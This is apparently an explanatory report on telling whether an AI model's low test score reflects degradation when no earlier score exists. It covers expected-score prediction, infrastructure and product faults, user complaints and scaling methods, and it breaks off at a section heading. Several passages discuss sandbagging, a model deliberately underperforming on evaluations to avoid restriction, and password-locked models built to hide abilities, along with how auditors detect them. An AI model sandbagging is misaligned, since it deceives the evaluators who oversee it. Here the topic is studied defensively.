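# Detecting degraded AI performance without a historical baseline

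## What does degraded performance mean when there is no earlier score?

An AI system's performance is degraded when its results are worse than they should be. The cause can be an accident, such as a software fault or careless compression of the model, or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Developers usually detect degradation by rerunning a test and comparing the new score with the old one. An outside evaluator often has no old score, because the model or the test is new or because nobody kept the results.

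Suppose a newly released language model scores 58% on a private biology test, and the evaluator must say whether that is the model's true level. If the same model had scored 70% in the spring, the evaluator would at least know that something had changed. "Degraded" is always a comparison. Without an earlier score, the evaluator can only compare the 58% with the score the model should be able to get, and must estimate that score from other evidence.

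### Expected scores and shortfalls

A baseline is the score or behaviour against which an evaluator compares a new measurement. A historical baseline is an earlier measurement of the same system. Where none exists, an expected score can take its place: a score predicted for the system from evidence other than its own past results on the same test. The observed score is the one the system actually got, and the gap between them is the residual:

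residual = observed score − expected score

If the biology model's results on public science tests predict a score of 67% and it actually scores 58%, its residual is 58 − 67 = −9 percentage points, and a negative residual means a shortfall.

Both the predicted score and the observed score can be off. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 tests and predicted scores that they had hidden from their method. The median error was 4.6 points. They also estimate that randomness in a model's output shifts its observed score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that using different testing software shifts it by more than 5 points on the same test. A nine-point shortfall is therefore a reason to look further, and how strongly it indicates degradation is a statistical question.

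"Should" is also ambiguous. The score a model should get can mean the score comparable models get, or the score this model could get under good conditions. If a developer left most biology out of the training data, the model may score below its peers on biology even when it is working as well as it can. A very strong model may match its peers even though a faulty server is lowering its score by ten points. An evaluator who reports a shortfall needs to say which standard the expected score represents.

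### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an item is one question or task in it. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that others call it a benchmark.

Held-out tasks are tasks that are not used to train or tune a system. Tuning includes the work of evaluators, who adjust prompts and settings until a model works properly. NAAIMES recommends doing this on one part of the items and reporting results from a separate part that the evaluators have not looked at. Hidden tasks are held-out tasks whose content is also kept secret from the public and the developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a testing programme that uses hidden tasks, at first for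 models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

The secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data. Contamination inflates scores, and it can make a sound model look degraded. If the biology model's training data included many of the public science questions, its public scores are too high, and so is the expected score of 67% based on them. The model then scores lower than expected on a clean private test, even though it has lost no ability.

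The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings an evaluator uses to test a model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two harnesses for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. The evaluation harness runs and grades the tasks, and the agent harness lets the model call tools and act on the results. A fault in either lowers the score.

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the tasks it receives. A provider may switch to cheaper hardware settings under the same model name, or a support assistant may start to get questions about a product that launched after the owner last tested the assistant. Drift makes even a genuine historical baseline outdated.

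### Five explanations of a low score

The simplest explanation is that the model never had the ability. For example, a developer trained a small model mostly on computer code, the private test covers protein chemistry, and 58% is the best the model can do. Its performance hasn't degraded, although a prediction based on its excellent coding scores may well have been higher.

A model may also have had the ability and lost it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower body of data, can erode skills that the new data do not exercise. Compression can do the same, most often through quantisation, which stores the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) at lower precision. A bank that fine-tunes a model on customer-service dialogues may get a more courteous model that makes more mistakes in arithmetic. The natural baseline is the parent model, the version before these changes,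 if the evaluator can get access to it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline in an exercise where one team altered models for another team to examine. The models meant to be harmless were not allowed to score more than five percentage points below their parents on any test in the exercise.

The weights may also be intact while the service or the harness is faulty. NAAIMES lists bugs in the software that runs the model, changes in a provider's configuration, and errors in the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Providers also differ in the length of text they accept, and a model that receives only the first half of a long report will fail questions about the second half. NAAIMES warns that such faults are hard to spot in aggregate results, and advises evaluators to check early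 results against scores from the developer or other published evaluations. A private test has no published score, but the evaluator can run a public benchmark through the same service. A normal result makes a general fault in the service less likely, but doesn't rule out a fault that only the private test would trigger, such as a cut-off that affects only long documents.

A test can also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Elicitation is the prompting, tooling or training meant to get the best performance a model can give, and poor elicitation can lower a score far more than most faults do. In the benchmark *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025, scored 33.33% with one general-purpose agent harness and 42.22% with CORE-Agent, according to its results page, *Claude Opus 4.5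 (November 2025)*. The same model reached 77.78% with a harness that the engineer Nicholas Carlini built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Correcting grading errors by hand raised the score to 95.5%. In one example Anthropic mentions, the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key read "96.124991…". Sayash Kapoor, one of the people behind the leaderboard, declared the benchmark solved on December 3, 2025, about a week after the first results were released, in a post collected under *Insights*.

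An evaluator who had expected 80% from Opus 4.5 and seen 42% would have recorded a 38-point shortfall even though nothing was wrong with the model. Roughly 36 points of the eventual gain came from the new harness and 18 from corrected grading, so the low score reflected both weak elicitation and a fault in the test. An evaluator also can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed allowance for a better harness. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.22% with Claude Code, while its best entry on the same leaderboard scored 51.11%.

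The remaining explanation is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model might give wrong answers about dangerous pathogens because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, or a dishonest developer might train it to do so. In either case, the model still has the ability that the low score hides. Taylor and colleagues made it possible to test whether an ability was hidden or lost by building models that did badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on some test. The password gave no hint about how to solve the tasks, so it could not have raised the score if the ability had been lost.

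These explanations can overlap. A developer who tries to delete a dangerous skill with a shallow method may only suppress it, so the model appears to have lost an ability it still has. A compressed model can also be served with a faulty chat template. All five explanations can produce the same 58%, but they call for different responses: accept the score, go back to the parent model, repair the service, improve the test, or investigate the model. Until the evaluator knows which applies, "shortfall" is a safer word than "degraded", which implies that something has gone wrong with the system.

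### What can stand in for the missing record

Six kinds of evidence can replace a historical baseline. They differ most in what an evaluator must have in hand.

| Substitute | What the evaluator compares | What the evaluator must have |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from other scores | The observed score with a score predicted from the model's results on other tests | Other scores for this model, and scores for many other models, some of them on the test in question |
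| Matched hidden tasks | Results on public tasks with results on secret tasks of the same kind and difficulty | Unpublished tasks with answers, and evidence that the two sets are equally hard |
| Answer patterns | The items the model got right and wrong with the pattern usual at its level | Item data: the model's answer to each item, and each item's difficulty as estimated from other models |
| The model's confidence | The accuracy implied by the model's confidence on new inputs with the accuracy expected of it | Unlabelled inputs, a measure of confidence such as answer probabilities, and some labelled items to calibrate it |
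| Reference copy | The answers of a service with those of a trusted running copy of the same model | The weights and hardware to run them, or a trusted provider |
| Intervention on the model | The same model before and after a new prompt, a disturbance to its weights, or a little training | Query access for prompts, the weights for disturbances, training access and a few correct examples for training |

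The requirement in the top row is harder to meet than it looks for the private biology test. Public scores for the new model are easy to find, but the evaluator can't use them to predict its score on the private test without first running that test on other models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept a benchmark in their main analysis only if at least eight models had scores on it.

An evaluator can look for signs of degraded performance in a model's answer patterns without an earlier run of that model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked models for improbable combinations, such as failures on easy items alongside successes on hard ones, using item difficulties estimated from a large group of models. The check mostly missed models that underperformed evenly across all items, because their answers resembled those of an ordinary model at a different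 ability level. To catch these cases, the researchers compared each model with its own historical ability estimate, which is unavailable when there is no earlier score.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can also be compared with chance. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing should score about 25%, and a score well below that implies that the model can recognise the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) took this reasoning from clinical tests for feigned impairment, but found that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The biology model's score of 58% is far above chance, so this comparison can't show whether its performance is degraded.

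Each substitute for an earlier score can miss some kinds of degradation, depending on its source. A prediction based on other models' scores will not reveal a weakness that all of those models share. Comparison with a reference copy reveals a fault in the service, but not damage that fine-tuning did to the weights before release, because the copy has the same damage. Training can recover suppressed ability, and Taylor and colleagues restored all their sandbagging models with a single correct demonstration. However, some harmless models also improved, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

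### Three situations without a usable record

"No earlier score" describes several different positions, and the evidence within reach depends on which one the evaluator is in.

Nobody, including the developer, has a long performance record for a new system. The evaluator may have the scores published at release, the results of other models and perhaps the parent model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that vendor-reported scores may be optimistic compared with independent reproductions, so an expected score based on the release scores may also be too high.

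An old system that is new to this evaluator is a much easier case because other people have already tested it. If its weights are public, the evaluator can also run a reference copy. The published scores are hard to compare with the evaluator's own, since they come from other test harnesses and perhaps from a different version served under the same name. For a hosted model, the evaluator also has to establish that today's service behaves like the one that produced those scores.

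The third position is the most deceptive because the evaluator has a reassuring record that doesn't cover the tasks in question. A hospital has tested its triage assistant every month for two years, always in English, when Spanish-speaking patients start to complain. Steady English scores don't show how well the assistant handled Spanish last year. Gaps in testing can also hide improvements. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single-attempt coding tasks, while the model had improved on longer and more complex work. The hospital needs an expected score for Spanish, just as the evaluator of a new model does, but it can use the English results as a control. If English scores hold steady while Spanish scores fall below expectation, a fault affecting the whole service is an unlikely explanation.

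## Do users and routine tests notice when a model gets worse?

Users often notice when a model gets worse, but late and without knowing what is wrong. Routine tests can miss the decline, even at a company with a long record of past scores. The most detailed evidence comes from two incidents at Anthropic, because the company later published what went wrong, when, and why its tests missed it.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

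In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become more frequent, so the company opened an investigation and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

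One was a routing error that began on August 5 and sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally misrouted more short requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It affected a far smaller share of requests made through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

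Even so, about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Developers send many messages, and if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. But in practice follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

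Another fault, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault began on August 25 and lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until September 2 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not say what share of requests the fault affected, only that "a small subset of users" might have seen the stray characters.

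The remaining bug was in the step that selects each next token. A model computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software draws from the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those candidates, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results, sometimes dropping the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the problem until late August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it could also have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, but again did not publish the share of requests affected.

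Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to a small group. The evaluations did not show the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that grades only the final answer can give the same score. The evaluations were also too noisy. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the score on a test spread evenly over the service by at most 0.8 points. That is less than the 1 to 3 points that scores vary between runs, according to an estimate by Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

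The faults eventually came to light because users kept complaining, and details in the complaints helped engineers isolate the causes. But users could not identify a cause themselves. When negative reports spiked on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change it had made that day.

### Three product changes in 2026

The next incident affected Claude Code and two related products. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026), Anthropic traced weeks of complaints to three changes it had made.

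On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company realized it had misjudged how much the loss found in its tests would matter. Users could raise the setting themselves, and Anthropic made it easier to find, but most kept the default. The company reversed the change on April 7.

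Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made past edits. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A caching bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. The model worked with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, a store of already processed text that makes follow-up requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

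The faulty code passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments, including a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

The last change limited answer length. On April 16, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions a product gives the model before the user's request. The line capped text between tool calls at 25 words, and final responses at 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed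 a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

A 3% drop on one evaluation out of a larger set could be due to chance, since running more tests makes it more likely that at least one score will fall. But the drop appeared for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic gave no margin of error and did not say whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3% of the original score.

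### Why the historical scores did not help

Anthropic had earlier scores to compare with in both incidents. It evaluated its systems regularly in 2025, and in 2026 it compared effort levels and checked the new prompt for regressions. But those tests didn't cover the conditions in which users saw worse performance. The routing error arose in live traffic, where Anthropic was not running evaluations continuously. The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and only in the public version of the tool, while many staff used a different version. The harm from the length limit showed up only on tasks outside the original test set.

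An outside evaluator might have been misled even more easily in 2026. The changes did not affect the API, which other software uses to call the models directly, so a benchmark run through it would have shown normal scores while Claude Code users struggled.

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic announced evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, continuous evaluation on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy. It also added checks for unexpected characters before each deployment. These measures did not prevent the second incident, which began less than six months later and came from the product built around the model. This time Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to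 the system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual release for changes that might lower intelligence.

Most companies that build on a model have less evidence of its accuracy, because nobody grades its live answers. They can monitor substitutes, such as how coherent or stable the answers are, but these may not fall when accuracy does. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns of a dialogue, before any monitor had a normal period for comparison. As the model failed, its replies became more alike and each still read coherently, so an alarm triggered by a fall in quality metrics would not have gone off.

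### Complaints about models that have not changed

In both incidents, users were right that something was wrong. But to decide how much weight to give a complaint, an evaluator also needs to know how readily people complain about a model that hasn't changed. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied making significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and users' expectations can also rise. An evaluator can't tell from complaints alone which has happened.

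Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two using records from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The researchers kept only models whose versions were fixed, because the vendor had published a dated version or the weights were public. That left 1,260,967 votes on 106 models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

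They then fitted a simple model to the votes:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = a constant for the pair of models + β × months since May 1, 2023

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change over time. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Across the whole period, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". That share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' choices between the two answers hardly changed, and in 2024 they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

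Harder questions could produce the same rise, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on easy, single-question English prompts and still found a rise of 1.30 points a month. Changes to the website did not explain it either. Changes to server settings are harder to rule out. The researchers tracked the length of each model's answers as a sign of such changes, and only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed their strict test of stability. Among pairs of those eight models, the rise was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month.

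The change seems to have been in the voters. Those who used the site for at least a month grew harsher on the same models by 1.90 points a month, and the later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were on their first vote. The most likely reason is that people had grown used to better models. The average model improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

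The study has limits. Arena's voters are volunteers with an interest in comparing AI systems, and they are identified by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The records contain no prompts or answers, and the votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become quicker to spot flaws. 92% of the votes date from 2024. The data end in August of that year, so the same pace may not hold for later years. Arena's votes were also blind, while Claude Code users who complained publicly knew which product they were judging and could read what others were saying about it.

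### What a complaint can justify

A sudden burst of complaints doesn't prove that a model has a fault. Rejections of unchanged models on Arena rose slowly, by under two points a month, but they could also jump. They rose by about 5 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on August 7, 2024, when traffic to the site surged.

Specific examples are stronger evidence than a burst of complaints. Rising standards could explain more complaints, but not Thai characters in an English answer. In 2026, Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback through Claude Code or posted reproducible examples online. The most thorough complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.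 InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that her symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later named, though the company did not confirm every claim. Even a complaint backed by a lot of data can correctly identify a decline but mistake its cause. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed part of the explanation, writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that a setting that hid the model's reasoning from the screen had not changed the reasoning itself.

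A complaint backed by a benchmark can also be wrong. In April 2026, the team behind the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) because its accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30, and that results on the six shared tasks had barely changed. If all tasks counted equally, the 24 new ones must have averaged around 65%, so most of the apparent fall came from harder tasks. The comparison was therefore not evidence of the problems that Claude Code did have that spring.

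The provider's first answer also doesn't establish whether a model has got worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. When Axios asked about the complaints for its April 16 article, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic referred the outlet to a March post about the effort setting. Anthropic had already fixed the caching bug by then, and it introduced the harmful length limit on April 16. A week later, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet in June it apologised for invisible limits on some AI-development requests in its model Claude Fable 5, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman,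 2026) reported that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model is sound. People catch bad answers while they are watching, but one user quoted by InfoQ said that an automated process may carry a mistake through several more tasks before anyone sees it.

Complaints are a good reason to run a test, but they cannot replace one. The test should use the same product, settings and kind of session as the people who complained. If human judges grade the answers, they should also grade answers from an unchanged model over the same period. Chen and colleagues used votes on other, unchanged models to correct for judges' rising standards, and the average apparent decline fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. If the weights are available, the unchanged model can be a reference copy of the suspect model.

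## How can a score be predicted for a system that has not been tested?

To predict a system's score on a test it has not taken, an evaluator can start from the computing power used to train it, its scores on other tests, its place on a common scale of capability, or a description of the test's tasks. These predictions differ in accuracy. If the system is already degraded, some predictions stay the same, while others fall along with the observed score and hide the shortfall.

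### From training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As developers use more compute to train larger models on more text, the models' error in predicting the next token (their loss) falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Test scores may follow a curve too. If they do, a developer can train and test a few small models, fit a curve to their scores, and use it to predict a much larger model's score.

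OpenAI used this method for GPT-4 in 2023. It fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, some trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, and extrapolated it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). The average followed a smooth trend, but results on individual problems did not always improve with scale. A failure on one particular problem would therefore have been much weaker evidence of a fault than a low average.

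Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, looked for a curve that leads directly from compute to accuracy. They settled on this one:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Suppose a small model scores 50% and a model with ten times the compute scores 66%. The left-hand side falls from 0.69 to 0.42, a factor of 0.6. Another tenfold increase in compute should multiply it by 0.6 again, giving 0.25, or an expected score of 78%. A straight line through the first two scores would give 82%.

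Multiple-choice scores need a correction first, because guessing alone earns some points. The researchers subtract the chance score and divide by the range between chance and a perfect score. On a test with four options per question, a score of 58% becomes (58 − 25) / 75 = 44%.

They fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Earlier methods had usually predicted the loss first and then the accuracy from the loss. In a separate comparison, these two-step methods missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points because errors in the first step carried over into the second, while the direct curve missed by 1.5 points.

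These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. All the models shared one training recipe, and the main experiments also fixed the ratio of training text to model size. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on predicting task scores from loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to a dataset of general web text, their models scored at chance on code and mathematics, however much compute they used. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also notes, in discussing earlier work on scaling, that different training data can give different task scores for the same compute. An evaluator who applies one developer's curve to another developer's model could easily find a shortfall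 that reflects only a different choice of data.

Work after the initial training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can also shift its scores substantially without changing the compute figure. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the best performance attainable at a given level of compute instead of the average. This standard is stricter because a model can match the average for its compute and still fall well short of the best attainable.

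In a newer approach, a neural network learns the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, against 3.56 for a standard logistic curve. But the network takes as input the model's accuracy at earlier points in its training, so an evaluator who had those figures would already have a historical record.

Predicting a score from training compute is useful for finding degradation because the prediction doesn't depend on the suspect system's own test results. If a faulty server takes ten points off every score the system gets, the predicted score stays the same and the whole loss appears in the residual. But few outsiders can use this method, because they would need to know the training compute and have several smaller models built with the same recipe to run on the private test. Even then, they could miss a flaw in the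 recipe itself, such as corrupted training data, because it would also lower the smaller models' scores and therefore the prediction.

### From the system's other scores

Most evaluators know little about a model's training but can find many of its published scores. These scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The task is then to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built such a table from developers' release documents and public leaderboards. Their raw collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but the table was almost empty, so they dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks that were rarely used. The remaining table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and its 2,604 scores fill 23.3% of the cells.

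The other three quarters can be filled in because the scores are strongly related. A model that does well on one hard mathematics test usually does well on others. Suppose two numbers can summarise each model, and two more can describe how much each of those numbers matters for a given benchmark. Describing the basic pattern then takes 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 numbers, and the table already has six times as many known scores from which to estimate them. Mathematicians call a table with this structure a rank-2 matrix.

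Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors for two reasons. When they hid known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, the error was lowest with two. In smaller tables with no gaps, two factors also accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a complete table with ten benchmarks had only seven models, and a few factors can easily describe seven models. The first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

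Their method, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s with the logit transform, ln(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. Going from 90% to 95% then counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. BenchPress next rescales every benchmark to the same mean and spread, and predicts each cell as follows:

predicted value = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

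The offsets record how far the model and the benchmark lie from the overall mean. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark. BenchPress finds them by alternating least squares. Starting from random values, it holds the benchmarks' values fixed and computes the models' values that best fit the known scores. It then holds the models' values fixed and updates the benchmarks', repeating both steps until the fit is good. A small penalty on large values keeps a few scores from producing extreme estimates. Finally, BenchPress reverses the rescaling and the logit transform to get back to percentages.

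A small example shows how this could produce the expected score of 67% for the private biology test. It leaves out the rescaling, the model offset and the penalty, and assumes that each of the three tests has an average score of 50%, which is a logit of 0. Each test's weights are already known from other models' results.

| Test | Weight on general ability | Weight on coding versus science | New model's score | Logit |
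|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test | 1 | +1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Public chemistry test | 1 | −1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Private biology test | 1 | −0.4 | to be predicted | to be predicted |

Let g be the new model's general ability and d its leaning towards coding. The two known scores give two equations:

g + d = 1.39

g − d = 0.41

The solution is g = 0.90 and d = 0.49. The predicted logit for biology is 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.70, which converts back to 67%. General ability alone would have predicted 71%. The second factor lowers the prediction because part of the model's good coding result reflects coding-specific ability that helps little in biology.

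The researchers measured BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points by repeatedly hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. BenchPress attaches a 90% prediction interval to each score. Some simpler regression methods were about as accurate but left cells blank when they had too little data. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table had them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

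Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the hidden scores. With the names of models and benchmarks visible, its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's. Without the names, the error was 4.7 points. The names may have let GPT-5.5 recall published results or a model's reputation, and published results would not help predict scores on a private test.

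An evaluator with no scores for a model has to choose which public tests to run first. In a search that added one benchmark at a time, the best five were GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both sets of hard academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With those five scores, BenchPress reproduced the models' public results with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced three of the five with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.55 points.

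Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The calculation counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and since a model in the table has 31 scores on average, up to 16% of the errors were zero for this reason. The researchers also chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. They advise repeating the search for a different table, so these five are a reasonable starting point but may not be the best choice for a private biology test.

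The scores in the table come from many harnesses and settings. BenchPress therefore predicts the score a typical public report would show, which may differ from the score an evaluator would measure with one fixed setup. An evaluator who wants a more precise comparison could run the private and public tests on a group of models in the same harness and build a smaller table from those results.

### From a common capability scale

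A simpler version of the same idea gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

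The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and it is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. Item response theory applies the same kind of curve to single questions.

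A computer fits all these numbers at once by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed both with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60. Its expected score on WinoGrande is therefore:

logistic(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.60) = 0.83, or 83%

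GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65, which gives an expected score of 93%. The published index uses a rescaled version of these numbers, so an evaluator can't put an index value straight into this formula.

The formula also helps in choosing a test, because a loss of capability is easiest to see when the test's difficulty is close to the system's capability. If some fault reduced GPT-5 to the level of GPT-4, its expected score on WinoGrande would fall by only ten points, because the test is easy for both. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.1, the score would fall from 63% to 38%.

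Ho and colleagues compared the fitted formula with actual scores. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula fits known scores, which is easier than predicting new ones.

The single number predicts scores less accurately when developers specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An evaluator who looked only at GeoBench might have suspected a fault in Claude, but the more likely explanation is that Anthropic had put more effort into coding. BenchPress's second factor can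 account for some of this specialisation, but a model with an unusual mix of strengths can still look degraded.

Very hard benchmarks cause the opposite problem. When nearly all models do badly on a new test, the data give little indication of where scores will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty in this case. When it does, the expected score for a strong new model is too low, and a real shortfall could go unnoticed. The formula also assumes that scores start from 0%, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests.

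### From a description of the tasks

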